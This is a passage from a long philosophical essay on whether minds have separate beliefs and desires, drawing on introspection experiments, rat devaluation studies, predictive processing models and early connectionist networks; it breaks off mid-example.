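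If they were less afraid, they failed to report it. Or one state may have controlled how close they went to the snake and another what they said about it, much as Anna can go to the door while the part of her that answers questions says nobody is there. That would count against the everyday idea that a single state of fear both keeps us away from snakes and makes us say we are afraid of them. Nisbett and Wilson found that most comparable studies had changed what people did without significantly changing what they said about their feelings. But a questionnaire can miss a small change in fear that shows up in behaviour. When Nisbett and Wilson asked the original researchers for the correlations between what people said and what they did, only three could still supply them, and all three correlations were close to zero.

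### Reasons for a choice one didn't make

In the stocking study, we can't tell whether position determined any particular shopper's choice, since some people would have picked the pair on the right anyway. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On three trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph the participant had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

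Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Including swaps that participants said in a final interview they had noticed earlier, the figure was no more than 26 per cent. People given unlimited time to choose noticed more often than people given two or five seconds. It made no difference whether the two faces looked alike.

The participants then explained choices they had not made. Independent raters who didn't know which trials were which found these explanations as emotional, detailed and confident as the explanations of real choices. Some participants mentioned features that only the swapped face had, which can't have been reasons for the original choice. For example, a person who had chosen a blonde might say that he liked the other woman's dark hair. Other explanations must have come from the original choice, as when someone praised the smile of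 a woman who looked solemn in the photograph he was holding.

It is less clear what the participants got wrong about their preferences. Many may have had only a slight preference, which changed when they saw the card and heard the question, or they may have had no preference until someone asked for one. The researchers warn against tying the scientific concept of intention too closely to common sense. But someone with no settled preference between two strangers' faces may still have firm views about whom she wants to marry.

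The same group later found that people also missed most swaps when tasting jam or smelling tea, though they noticed up to half when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Vogel, Hall and colleagues produced the reverse effect in *The right face at the wrong place* (2024). People confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they had reached it by the wrong movement, and this changed their later preferences. So saying what we want may sometimes help to determine what we want, in which case a report that is false when we make it can become true.

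### A shovel for the chicken shed

Some striking false explanations come from patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain, to control severe epilepsy. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech and sees what is to the right of the point they are looking at. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient, P.S., a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to point to pictures that matched what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken, and his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, chose a shovel. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

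The hemisphere that spoke had not seen the snow, so it could not know why the left hand chose the shovel. P.S. still stated his answer as fact, not as a guess. In other tests, Gazzaniga flashed an instruction such as "walk" to the right hemisphere. When a patient got up and was asked why, he might say he was going to get a drink. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes up explanations for what the rest of the brain does, in healthy people as well as in patients.

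These cases show that a person can sincerely give a false reason without any sense of making it up. They do not show how often the rest of us do this, because only a few patients have given such results, and surgery had cut P.S.'s speaking hemisphere off from the true cause. They also do not show that P.S. had no beliefs or desires. It is natural to say that his right hemisphere saw snow and thought of a shovel. An eliminativist would need another description, and the experiment does not help her find one.

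### Children and the Smarties tube

A researcher shows a child a Smarties tube and asks what is in it. The child says "Smarties", and the researcher opens the tube to show that it contains pencils. She closes it again and asks what the child first thought was in it. About 70 per cent of three-year-olds say "Pencils", although they said "Smarties" a minute earlier.

In *How we know our minds* (1993), Alison Gopnik takes this, and the same children's trouble with other people's mental states, as evidence that we know our own minds much as we know other people's, by applying a theory. On her account, we only seem to perceive our own beliefs directly.

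Many of Gopnik's commentators, including Goldman, thought that the children had trouble processing information rather than lacking a theory. If the children struggle to recover a belief they have given up, as Harris suggested, the test provides little evidence about whether a child can recognise a belief while she has it, which is what Goldman's simulator needs to do. Gopnik replied that her critics had nearly all proposed different explanations, so if there was a better one, it certainly wasn't obvious, but their disagreement doesn't show that they were all wrong.

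Later evidence suggests that children know some of their own states better than other people's. In two studies by Gonzales, either the child or somebody else looked into one box but not another, and the child had to say when that person knew what was inside. Three- and four-year-olds judged their own knowledge better than the other person's in the first study, of 66 children, and again in the second, of 43. The children also seemed to theorise about both their own minds and other people's, so theorising may be only one of the methods they use. Two- and three-year-olds say "I don't know" more readily than they point out that somebody else doesn't know. However, by some estimates children understand other people's false beliefs about a year before their own, which is hard to reconcile with Goldman's view.

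In *Reading One's Own Mind*, Nichols and Stich ask what evidence we would use if we worked out our own beliefs by applying a theory. Our behaviour can't be enough, because people can sit still and tell us in detail what they are thinking. Psychologists have checked such reports by asking people to think aloud during tasks such as multiplying 36 by 24, then comparing the steps they report with the steps the calculation requires. Gopnik suggested that we might also detect a vague inner activity, which she called the "Cartesian buzz". Nichols and Stich say they have no idea how anyone could get from a buzz to the conclusion that she wants to spend next Christmas in Paris. They add that if the theory could draw on the beliefs and desires themselves, it would be unnecessary. They propose instead that we have a separate mechanism that monitors our own mental states.

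Both sides in this dispute accept that people have beliefs. Gopnik thinks that the four-year-old who says "I thought it was Smarties" has learned something true, whether or not she used a theory to learn it. Nichols and Stich assume that the mind contains beliefs and desires as two different kinds of state, and say they won't defend the assumption. Their monitoring mechanism would have nothing to monitor if there were no such states.

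### Choosing homes and films

Recent work on adults gives a more favourable picture of self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make a hundred choices between pairs of rental homes, each described in a table by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Another group chose between real films, knowing they would have to watch the trailer for one they had picked. Afterwards, participants said how much they had cared about each feature and whether they had used any of three shortcuts, such as deciding on a single feature alone.

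The researchers then estimated from each person's choices how much weight they had actually given each feature. In its full form, their model multiplies the value of each feature by its weight and adds up the results, as in the example of Anna and the door. For homes, the correlation between the reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. For films it was 0.57. About half of those choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations were only slightly lower when these people were excluded. People were less accurate in describing how they had combined the features. Between 35 and 47 per cent described their method correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

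Nisbett and Wilson had predicted that an outsider would do as well as the chooser, because both would rely on the same general ideas about what influences people. Morris and colleagues tested this by showing other people all of a chooser's choices and paying them to work out the chooser's weights. These observers did substantially worse, even though the choosers were not paid for accuracy. For homes, the choosers' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the real weights as the observers' estimates did, and for films five times as much. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes. The average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

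The researchers do not claim that this proves introspection. The choosers may have known things about themselves that the observers didn't, such as which homes they had liked in the past. But if they were relying on memories of earlier choices, we would expect people with more experience of choosing homes or films to be more accurate, and they were not. A more serious limitation is that the researchers set out every relevant feature in a table and told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, which is seldom how people choose a home and never how they choose a friend.

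These results are compatible with the stocking study. People may know fairly well how much they cared about the things they considered, and fail to notice influences that they never considered, such as which pair came last. (*Self-Interpretability* (2025) takes up the question of accurate self-report for language models.)

Someone who says that she cares a lot about size seems to be reporting a desire, and her report matches something that affects her choices. That is some evidence that "caring about size" describes a real state, and it is better evidence than the confident reports of people who had been handed the wrong photograph. The results are weaker evidence for a belief-desire structure. The models do separate how things are (the size of the home) from how much they matter (the weight on size), but all the models the researchers compared make this separation, so the comparison could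 not have shown that it was wrong. The experiment also supplied the facts in a table, which left little room for them to become mixed up with what people wanted, as they do in Anna's state a.

### Can we introspect that there are attitudes?

William Lycan has replied to eliminativists in the spirit of G. E. Moore, who answered sceptics about the external world by holding up his hands. Lycan thinks we should be more confident of an ordinary claim about what somebody wants or believes than of any philosophical premise that eliminativists use against it. We know our own wants and beliefs by introspection. For example, I can be sure that I want a drink even if I'm unsure whether neuroscientists will find a use for the word "desire".

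The experiments weaken Lycan's reply in one respect, because it relies on how sure we are, and people can be just as sure when they are wrong. People who explained a choice they had not made sounded as certain as those who explained a real one, and Morris and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as more insightful were no more accurate. But these people were wrong about their reasons, or about which face they had preferred. It doesn't follow that we could be equally wrong in thinking that we prefer anything at all.

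Churchland answers that introspection can be no better than the concepts we bring to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Nisbett and Wilson in support of this kind of doubt, but the support is weak, since they were discussing the causes of our judgements and took it for granted that we make them. Learned concepts can also be accurate. Medical students have to learn to see a fracture on an X-ray, and the fracture is really there. We learned to find beliefs in ourselves, but that doesn't tell us whether the concept of belief is more like "fracture" or more like "demon". Churchland has shown that Lycan's confidence could be misplaced, but he needs other evidence to show that it is.

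Rosenberg thinks introspection misleads us into concluding that our thoughts are about things, because the words and images that pass through our minds seem to be about things. He argues that this is an illusion, because no arrangement of matter in the brain could be about anything. His case rests on that claim about matter, which naturalistic theories of content are meant to refute. He uses introspection only to explain why we find the claim so hard to accept.

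Keith Frankish and others similarly argue that introspection misrepresents our conscious experiences as having special qualities that they lack. They can say this because they still accept that the mind represents things, sometimes falsely. Someone who denies all content can't say the same about beliefs, and faces Broad's complaint that a misjudgement is itself a mental state. This is less of a problem for someone who denies only that our contentful states divide into beliefs and desires, since introspection could then be misrepresenting how those states are organised.

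In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) gives a less drastic reason to doubt Lycan. Carruthers holds that we know our own attitudes by interpretation. If so, Lycan would lack direct introspective evidence for most attitudes, though he could still maintain that ordinary claims about them are more plausible than the arguments against them. Carruthers also doesn't think that our interpretations are generally false.

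It would be hard for any experiment on self-reports to show that people have no attitudes. To catch somebody in a mistake about what she believes or wants, a researcher needs a better guide than her word, such as an earlier questionnaire, the face she pointed to or the pattern of her choices. Taking this as evidence of her real attitude assumes that she has one. If the researcher takes it only as evidence of what she did, he has found that her words and actions don't match, which could be because she has no attitudes or because she misreported them. To tell which, he would have to intervene on the states that produce her actions. For example, he could tell Anna that the knock was next door and see whether she is still as likely to ring a friend, as she should be if she has separate beliefs and desires.

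## What neuroscience finds about belief and desire in decision-making

Telling Anna that the knock was next door would change what she believes but not what she wants. For decades, psychologists have done the reverse with rats, changing what an animal wants without changing what it has learned about how to get it. These experiments bear directly on whether a decision system has a belief-desire structure, and they don't depend on self-reports.

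### Making a food unattractive

Psychologists call the test outcome devaluation, and *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* describes a typical version. Rats learned two actions, one that earned grain pellets and one that earned sucrose pellets. The day after training ended, each rat spent an hour in a feeding cage with 15 grams of one of the foods. A rat that has just eaten a lot of one food tends to lose interest in it but will still eat something else. The researchers then returned the rat to the training box for ten minutes, where it could perform both actions but neither earned food. Afterwards they offered it both foods, to check that it had lost interest in the one it had been fed.

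Suppose a rat has learned that one action brings sucrose and another brings a different food. After eating its fill of sucrose, it does less of the first action but carries on with the second. The most likely explanation is that the rat had stored which action brings which food and combined this with its new distaste for sucrose. If it had lacked either, it would have treated the two actions alike. It can't just be less hungry, because then it would do less of both. It also can't have learned during the test that the sucrose action leads to something it dislikes, because the action leads to nothing during the test.

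*Goals and Habits in the Brain* defines an action as goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of its outcome and the animal wants that outcome at the time. Much of the theory comes from the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, cite their work for the idea that goal-directed action depends on two separate associations. An instrumental belief connects an action with its outcome, and an incentive connects the outcome with a value.

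Anna, whose visits to the door depend on the mixed state a, would pass a crude version of this test. After a day with friends, her level of a would be low, and she would be less likely to get up when somebody knocked. Evolution might have connected loneliness with doors without her representing that doors lead to company. But in the rat experiments, the researchers choose arbitrarily which food goes with which action. Nothing in a rat's nature could connect sucrose with one action rather than another, so the rat must have learned the connection, in a form that lets a change in the food's value alter the action.

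Contingency degradation is the rat's equivalent of telling Anna about the knock. Researchers leave the food just as attractive but deliver it equally often when the animal does nothing, so acting no longer makes a difference. An animal that soon stops acting is using what it knows about the effects of its actions. If an animal passes both tests, we can change its behaviour by changing either what it expects or what it wants, as we would predict if it has a belief-desire structure.

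However, the labels do not explain these results. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* points out that researchers can safely call an action goal-directed only after the test, because the result defines the term. The explanation is the further inference that the animal has stored what its actions lead to.

The rat that still wants grain also keeps trying to get it during the test, even though the action no longer produces any. Whatever guides the rat is out of date, as a belief can be. Rosenberg, Hutto and Myin could reply that a stuck thermometer has no false beliefs either, and the experiment doesn't settle that dispute. But a stored state that can be out of date, and that affects action only in combination with a separate liking, does much of what we expect a belief to do.

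### Habits and brain lesions

Some actions fail the test. For example, an animal may keep pressing a lever for a food it no longer wants, which psychologists call a habit. *Motivational control of habits* quotes a definition on which habits are "simply triggered by the appropriate stimulus". On this definition, the lever triggers the pressing whether or not the animal still wants the food.

Whether the animal has a habit often depends on how much practice it has had. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for one flavour of Ensure, a nutritional drink. Before one test they could drink that flavour for 45 minutes, and before another they had a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for. Evidence is mixed, even in rats, for the usual view that longer practice removes this sensitivity.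 According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, many studies found that actions did not become habitual even after extensive training.

Stronger evidence that there are two systems comes from brain lesions. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, a region at the front of the brain, ignore changes in the value of a goal however long they have trained. *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task* reports that damage to the neighbouring infralimbic cortex makes rats more sensitive to value. The striatum, deeper in the brain, is similarly divided. *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions* (Lipton, Gonzales and Citri, 2019) reviews work, mostly on rodents, in which goal-directed action needs the part nearer the midline and habit needs the outer part.

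These lesions separate goal-directed action from habit, but not belief from desire. A rat with prelimbic damage may press the lever as before because it has lost its knowledge of what the lever brings, its sense of what the food is now worth, or the ability to combine the two. To show that belief and desire are distinct in the brain, researchers would have to damage one and show that the other survived.

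Habits are a problem for some explanations that cite beliefs and desires, but not for folk psychology as a whole. If a woman sets off for her old office on the first day of a new job, people already recognise that she did so out of habit, not because she wanted to go there. We would have to revise our picture of ourselves only if habits were far more common than we think and we regularly invented beliefs and desires to explain them afterwards.

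### The human versions

People can pass the devaluation test too. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* describes an experiment in which fourteen people learned which pictures tended to lead to which outcomes. After the researchers made one outcome less valuable, the participants chose its picture less often, even though they received no outcomes during the test.

Researchers have found it much harder to make people fail. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, some participants learned to respond to signals to avoid electric shocks to one wrist or the other. The researchers then disconnected one wrist and told the participants it was safe. Someone acting purely for a goal should ignore the signal for the safe wrist and keep responding to the other, while someone acting from habit should find it harder to treat the two signals differently. This was one of five experiments, using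 different tasks, in which longer training did not make people more habitual. In *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress*, neither five times as much training nor distracting people while they learned made a difference.

An earlier study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues found that people who practised longer acted more out of habit, but several groups have since failed to repeat the result. Some researchers think people form habits so quickly that extra practice adds nothing. *The evaluation of devaluation* gives a simpler explanation, that many of the supposed habits weren't habits. Researchers usually devalue a snack by asking people to eat a lot of it, but they can't force anyone to eat, and some participants are embarrassed to overeat. Someone who still wants the snack has a good reason to keep working for it. When the researchers replaced food with money,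 longer training again made no difference.

Other tests have not resolved the matter. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports that the test detected no habit after three days of training. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, however, reports an effect of longer training. It suggests that other laboratories have missed this effect because everyday habits take weeks or months to form in familiar places, while laboratory training is usually short, crowded into a few sessions and done at someone else's request.

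Whether a person acts from habit or for a goal may depend as much on how long she has to think as on how much she has practised. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports experiments in which people switched between two sets of learned responses, one of which they had practised more. Those with the most practice favoured the more familiar responses when they answered in about half a second to a second. When they took two and a half to three seconds, the bias largely disappeared.

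At least some human decisions seem to depend on separate states for facts and wants. In these studies, people stopped protecting a wrist when they learned it was safe, and stopped choosing an outcome when it lost value. A system that mixed facts and wants together, as Anna's does, would struggle to change in such specific ways. We can't infer from the failure to produce habits how many of our decisions are like this, because laboratory tasks give people a clear goal and a reason to think about it. The participants also learned about the wrist by being told, so they could use the information only because they understood what was said. Rats lack this ability, and the tests do not explain it.

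### Expectations across the mouse brain

Devaluation experiments infer inner states from behaviour, but neuroscientists have also looked for such states directly. Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, analysed recordings made by the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration in which different laboratories train mice on the same task. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned water, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a delay. The probability that the pattern would appear on the right was either 0.2 or 0.8, and it switched between the two without warning every 20 to 100 trials.

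On some trials the pattern had no contrast, so the mouse couldn't see it and could only guess from what had happened before. The 139 mice were right on 58.7 per cent of these trials, which is better than chance and not far below the 61.1 per cent achieved by a simulated observer that chose using the best possible estimate of the probability. The mice therefore had some expectation about where the pattern would appear.

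In the half-second or so before the pattern appeared, the researchers could read this expectation from activity in 73 of 242 brain regions, or 30 per cent. About twelve regions would pass the test by chance, but a stricter analysis that also used brain imaging still left 58. These regions included the first relay for signals from the eye, the primary visual cortex, and areas that control movement or lie at the front of the brain. The mice's posture and eye position explained some of the signal, but far from all of it. When the pattern was invisible, the signal also predicted which way the mouse would turn.

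Folk psychology includes no claims about where in the head beliefs are, so an expectation spread over dozens of brain regions could still be a single belief. It would be natural to speak of one expectation if the regions always changed together, but less clear what the mouse expected if their activity sometimes reflected different expectations. Findling and colleagues found that the regions pass information about the expectation back and forth in loops, which may help to keep them consistent.

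The way the mice formed the expectation is a bigger problem for the everyday picture. The model that best predicted their choices averaged their own recent actions, giving the latest the most weight. Suppose a mouse puts the probability of "right" at 0.6, and each new action counts for a little under a fifth of the average, roughly the figure the researchers' estimates imply. The mouse chooses right, but the pattern was on the left. An average of where the patterns had been would fall to about 0.49. The mouse's average rises to about 0.67 because it chose right.

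A belief about the pattern should move towards the evidence, but this state can move away from it. This does little harm in practice, because mice usually choose correctly when they can see the pattern, so their past choices mostly match where it was. At its best, the method loses only 1.9 per cent in accuracy compared with ideal reasoning. We might say that the mouse has a belief but updates it badly, or that it has a tendency to repeat its choices, which works nearly as well as a belief.

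Findling and colleagues grant that some might prefer to call the signal movement preparation or attention, but they think the name matters less than whether the signal behaves as a prior expectation should, by predicting choices and reflecting several past trials. That seems right for their purposes, but the name matters here because being ready to turn right is not the same as believing that the pattern will be on the right. The task can't fully separate the two, since the side where the pattern was more likely to appear was also the side where turning was more likely to earn water. A state that tracked only the value of each turn would have looked much the same.

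In *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice* (Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2024), mice judged the pitch of a tone while the reward for one answer was sometimes larger than for the other. The researchers could read the tone from the auditory cortex whatever rewards the mice expected, while neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex combined expected reward with choice. This looks more like a belief-desire structure, with information about the world in one place and its importance to the animal added elsewhere. But a representation of a tone is closer to perception than to belief. Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024) found less separation in *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*. In mice trained to report changes in an ambiguous image, small groups of neurons in most brain areas added up the evidence, and the same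 groups drove preparation for movement.

### Desires as predictions

Some neuroscientists think the division between belief and desire is a mistake in principle. According to predictive processing, a theory associated with Karl Friston, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and tries to reduce the error in its predictions. It can do this by changing the prediction to fit the world, as in perception, or by acting so that the world fits the prediction. On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry and therefore expects to press it. Friston and others have called this picture of the mind a "desert landscape", because it contains predictions but no goals, drives or desires.

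The philosopher Andy Clark defends a version of this in *Beyond desire?* (2019). He accepts that we are motivated, but says that desires emerge as webs of prior "beliefs", some of which are positioned to bring about actions, and that a single construct plays both roles. If he is right, people, like Anna, have no basic division between belief and desire. Clark thinks this gives us a richer account of choice.

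Yon and colleagues object that one state can't be both a belief and a desire, because a belief should change to fit the world, while a desire should lead us to change the world to fit it. On the predictive account, when I reach for a mug, I move because my brain predicts that my hand is already there. The brain has to give less weight to signals from the hand so that they don't correct this prediction. Yet people can watch their hands as they reach, and adjust when something knocks their hands off course. So it seems that I must register where my hand is while aiming to have it somewhere else. Yon and colleagues allow that some levels of the brain may not distinguish belief from desire, but they don't think this can be true of every level.

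They also cite addiction, in which some people expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel compelled to take it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things that they believe will have no effect. Such cases are hard to describe without separating what people expect from what drives them. But Clark could say that the addict has two predictions, that she will take the drug and that she won't enjoy it. The cases show that there is more than one state, but those states could all be predictions.

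*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) raises a more serious problem, which it takes from the philosopher Colin Klein. Suppose I drink because I predict that I drink water when I'm thirsty. The prediction has to resist evidence, or I could remove the prediction error by concluding that I sometimes stay thirsty. But when I learn that the water is contaminated, I must give up the prediction at once. An exception for contaminated water would solve this case, but I would need countless other exceptions too. If I have a separate desire, I can stop wanting the water and keep all my beliefs about where it is. This is another case of outcome devaluation, which rats can also handle.

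### Predictive models with desires in them

Junker and colleagues argue that there are really two theories here. One explains action by stubborn, optimistic predictions and has no place for desire. In the other, which Friston and colleagues introduced in 2015, an agent compares possible courses of action, or policies, and favours those with the lowest "expected free energy". This has two parts:

expected free energy = expected ambiguity + risk

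Ambiguity is lower when a policy should leave the agent less uncertain. Risk is lower when the policy should bring outcomes closer to those the agent prefers. If q(o) is the probability of outcome o under the policy, and p(o) is the weight that the agent's preferences give it, the standard measure is

risk = Σ q(o) ln[q(o)/p(o)]

A different Anna could decide in this way. Her preferences give 0.9 to having company and 0.1 to being alone. She hears a knock and thinks she has a 0.7 chance of company if she goes to the door and 0.05 if she stays put. The risk of going is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.15. The risk of staying is 0.05 ln(0.05/0.9) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.1), or about 1.99. If the two actions are equally informative, she will probably go. If she then learns that the knock was next door, her 0.7 drops to 0.05, and going to the door is no better than staying. But her 0.9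 hasn't changed, so if ringing a friend gives her a 0.7 chance of company, she has as much reason to ring as she had to answer the door.

This Anna has a belief-desire structure, although every number in the model is a probability. Junker and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that prefers to see red but lives in an entirely blue world. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red, because the model stores its preferences separately from what it has learned about its surroundings.

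Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) similarly argue, in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, that predictive models of movement control need no desires, but that models of decision-making do have them. They simulate an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons to show that terms in the mathematics correspond to what an agent desires and how strongly it desires it. They also think the models could improve on everyday talk by distinguishing a drive for information from a drive for reward. *Active Inference* (2026) goes further, claiming that such models explicitly preserve the classical division between belief and desire.

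Some of the theory's own proponents disagree. Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston have written that a preference becomes "simply a belief about what it expects to do". Junker and colleagues reply that a "belief" in this literature is only a probability distribution, which can work as a belief or as a desire depending on its place in the system. I think this is right, so we can't tell from the models' vocabulary whether desires exist. That depends on whether a preference can stay the same while expectations change, and the reverse.

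Whether an agent's preferences stay separate from its expectations depends on how it learns what to prefer. Noor Sajid and colleagues built an agent that comes to prefer whatever it encounters most often. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village, trying dishes at random. It happens to eat spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that it likes spaghetti, and eats it every night from then on, so its preferences and expectations have merged. Devaluation experiments suggest that real animals don't learn preferences this way. A rat that has just spent an hour with a pile of sucrose wants it less, even though it has encountered a great deal of it.

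Friston's more general idea, the free energy principle, doesn't settle the matter either. It holds that anything that keeps itself in existence, even a bacterium or a birch tree, behaves as though it were predicting its surroundings. If this means only that we can describe such things this way, it places no limits on the mechanisms inside them. Junker and colleagues conclude that the principle is then compatible with desires. The same mathematics could describe a birch tree with no desires and a human being with many.

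### What recordings leave open

Even complete recordings of a brain would not tell us where to look for a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made much the same point as the functionalists: looking for beliefs in the details of the brain's wiring is a mistake, like looking for a program's symbols in a computer's circuits. On this view, finding an expectation spread over 58 regions of a mouse's brain is not evidence against beliefs, just as finding a letter's data scattered over a computer's disk is not evidence that the letter doesn't exist.

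Pylyshyn's claim about abstract organisation can be tested at its own level, unlike the claim of the alchemist who defended his spirits by moving them to a level that chemists couldn't reach. Healthy rats could have kept working for sucrose when they were sick of it, as rats with prelimbic damage largely do. If people ignored every change in what they knew or valued, we would have good reason to deny that they had a belief-desire structure, whatever their neurons were like. Neurons are still relevant, because if every change to the brain that altered what an animal expected also altered what it wanted, it would be hard to maintain that expecting and wanting were separate at any level.

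Recordings also leave open how much like a belief something has to be before we call it one. Like a belief, the rat's link between an action and sucrose comes from experience, combines with a liking and can be out of date. But as far as the experiments show, the rat can't use it to draw conclusions about anything else, whereas someone who learns that Henry's pet is a scorpion can conclude that it is poisonous. Yon and colleagues say that their "belief-like" states needn't be sentences in the head such as "I think my keys are in my pocket", and may be no more than patterns of activity in a sensory system. Someone could accept all their arguments and still think the everyday notion of belief is badly wrong.

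Whether the mouse with the wheel has a belief depends on how strictly we define belief. Its expectation guides what it does, reflects the past and is usually accurate, but a mistake can push it further from the truth. If beliefs must respond to evidence, this expectation is at best a poor imitation of one. If they need only guide action in roughly the right way, the mouse believes that the pattern will be on the right. People could disagree about which definition to use even if they agreed about what every neuron in the mouse is doing.

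## Network models and the search for separately stored beliefs

Neuroscientists can't yet trace how every connection in a mouse's brain contributes to a choice, so they can't easily say whether an expectation spread over dozens of regions is one state or many. In an artificial neural network, they could look at every connection. Over thirty years ago, Ramsey, Stich and Joseph Garon built a very small network to argue that if human memory works similarly, people have no beliefs.

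### Propositional modularity

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, start from what they think common sense assumes about attitudes. Attitudes have contents, and they cause other attitudes and eventually behaviour. They are also "functionally discrete", meaning that a person can gain, lose or act on one without the others. Ramsey and colleagues call this combination propositional modularity, a term from Stich's 1983 book.

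Ramsey and colleagues illustrate this with Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. This is odd, but we have no trouble understanding it. They accept that nobody could have a belief about car keys without knowing a good deal about cars and keys, but they argue that once Henry has this background, he can gain or lose the one belief by itself.

Common sense also distinguishes the beliefs and desires that lead to an action from others that could have done so. Alice goes to her office. She wants to send some e-mails and talk to her research assistant, and she knows that she can do both there. Perhaps only the wish to see her assistant moved her, although she would have gone for the e-mails if he had been away. Similarly, Inspector Clouseau hears from the butler that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train.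 Clouseau knows that the hotel has closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on what he knows about the hotel, the train or both, and we assume that there is a fact about which he used.

Most psychological models of memory before the 1980s fitted these assumptions. In a semantic network like the one Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing anything else. She can also check whether the program activated that node when it answered a question.

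### Where Network A stores the fact that dogs have fur

Ramsey and colleagues contrast this with a connectionist network, which consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. Each unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds the results to a fixed number called its bias, and turns the total into its own activation. A learning algorithm sets the weights. It compares the network's output with the right answer, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

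Their Network A had 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. The researchers encoded each proposition as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. "Dogs" was 11000011 and "fur" was 00001111. They trained the network on ten truths, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", and six falsehoods, such as "Cats have fins", and stopped when its output was above 0.9 for every truth and below 0.1 for every falsehood. If each unit feeds every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and 5 biases, so everything it has learned is stored in 73 numbers.

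Network A had also learned more than a list of answers, since it responded correctly to "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", neither of which was among its training examples.

No separate part of the network stores the proposition that dogs have fur. When the researchers entered that proposition, many weights and all four hidden units helped produce the answer, and many of the same weights help produce the answers about cats' fur or fishes' legs. In a semantic network, we can ask whether the node for dogs' fur was active when the program answered a question about cats. Ramsey and colleagues think this question makes no sense for Network A. If our memories are like that, it makes no sense to ask whether Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train.

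Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, this would add one node. Network B differed from Network A in many places, and none of the differences was the new belief. They add that we could train indefinitely many networks to store the fact that dogs have fur, and that these would have nothing in common that a connectionist could describe. Common sense treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a real psychological kind, but on the connectionist account they would be a miscellaneous collection.

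The argument from Network B is the weaker of the two. Networks that start from different random weights usually end up different even if they learn exactly the same things, so the differences between A and B can't all come from the proposition about fish eggs. Functionalists have also always expected one belief to take many physical forms. Ramsey and colleagues reply that their networks are meant to compete with semantic networks as accounts of thinking itself, not of the machinery underneath. But a functionalist who treats Network A as machinery can still look for beliefs at a higher level. The argument about Clouseau is harder to avoid because it concerns what the beliefs do.

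### Could separate beliefs be hidden in the weights?

Critics suggested that a network might store separate beliefs in a form that is hard to see. In the same way, a letter can be scattered over a computer's disk, yet a programmer who understands the system can still delete a single sentence from it. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a network might have such a hidden scheme, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought the critics had to show that this was likely.

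Ramsey and colleagues rejected two suggestions about where a network might store a belief. The first was that the belief is the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network processes the proposition. But that pattern disappears as soon as the network processes something else, whereas you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without often thinking about it. The second was that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. They replied that we cannot separate the disposition to respond to one proposition from the disposition to respond to another, so we can't say that one was at work while the other was idle.

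This reply assumes that if the weights holding one piece of information are active, everything else held in those weights is active too. Forster and Saidel (1994) deny this in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, where they build a model as a counterexample. A much simpler case can show how the assumption can fail.

Suppose a network has two inputs and one output, which measures how strongly Clouseau suspects the butler. News about the train goes in as (1, 1) and news about the hotel as (1, −1). The learned weights are 0.7 and 0.3:

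suspicion = 0.7 × first input + 0.3 × second input

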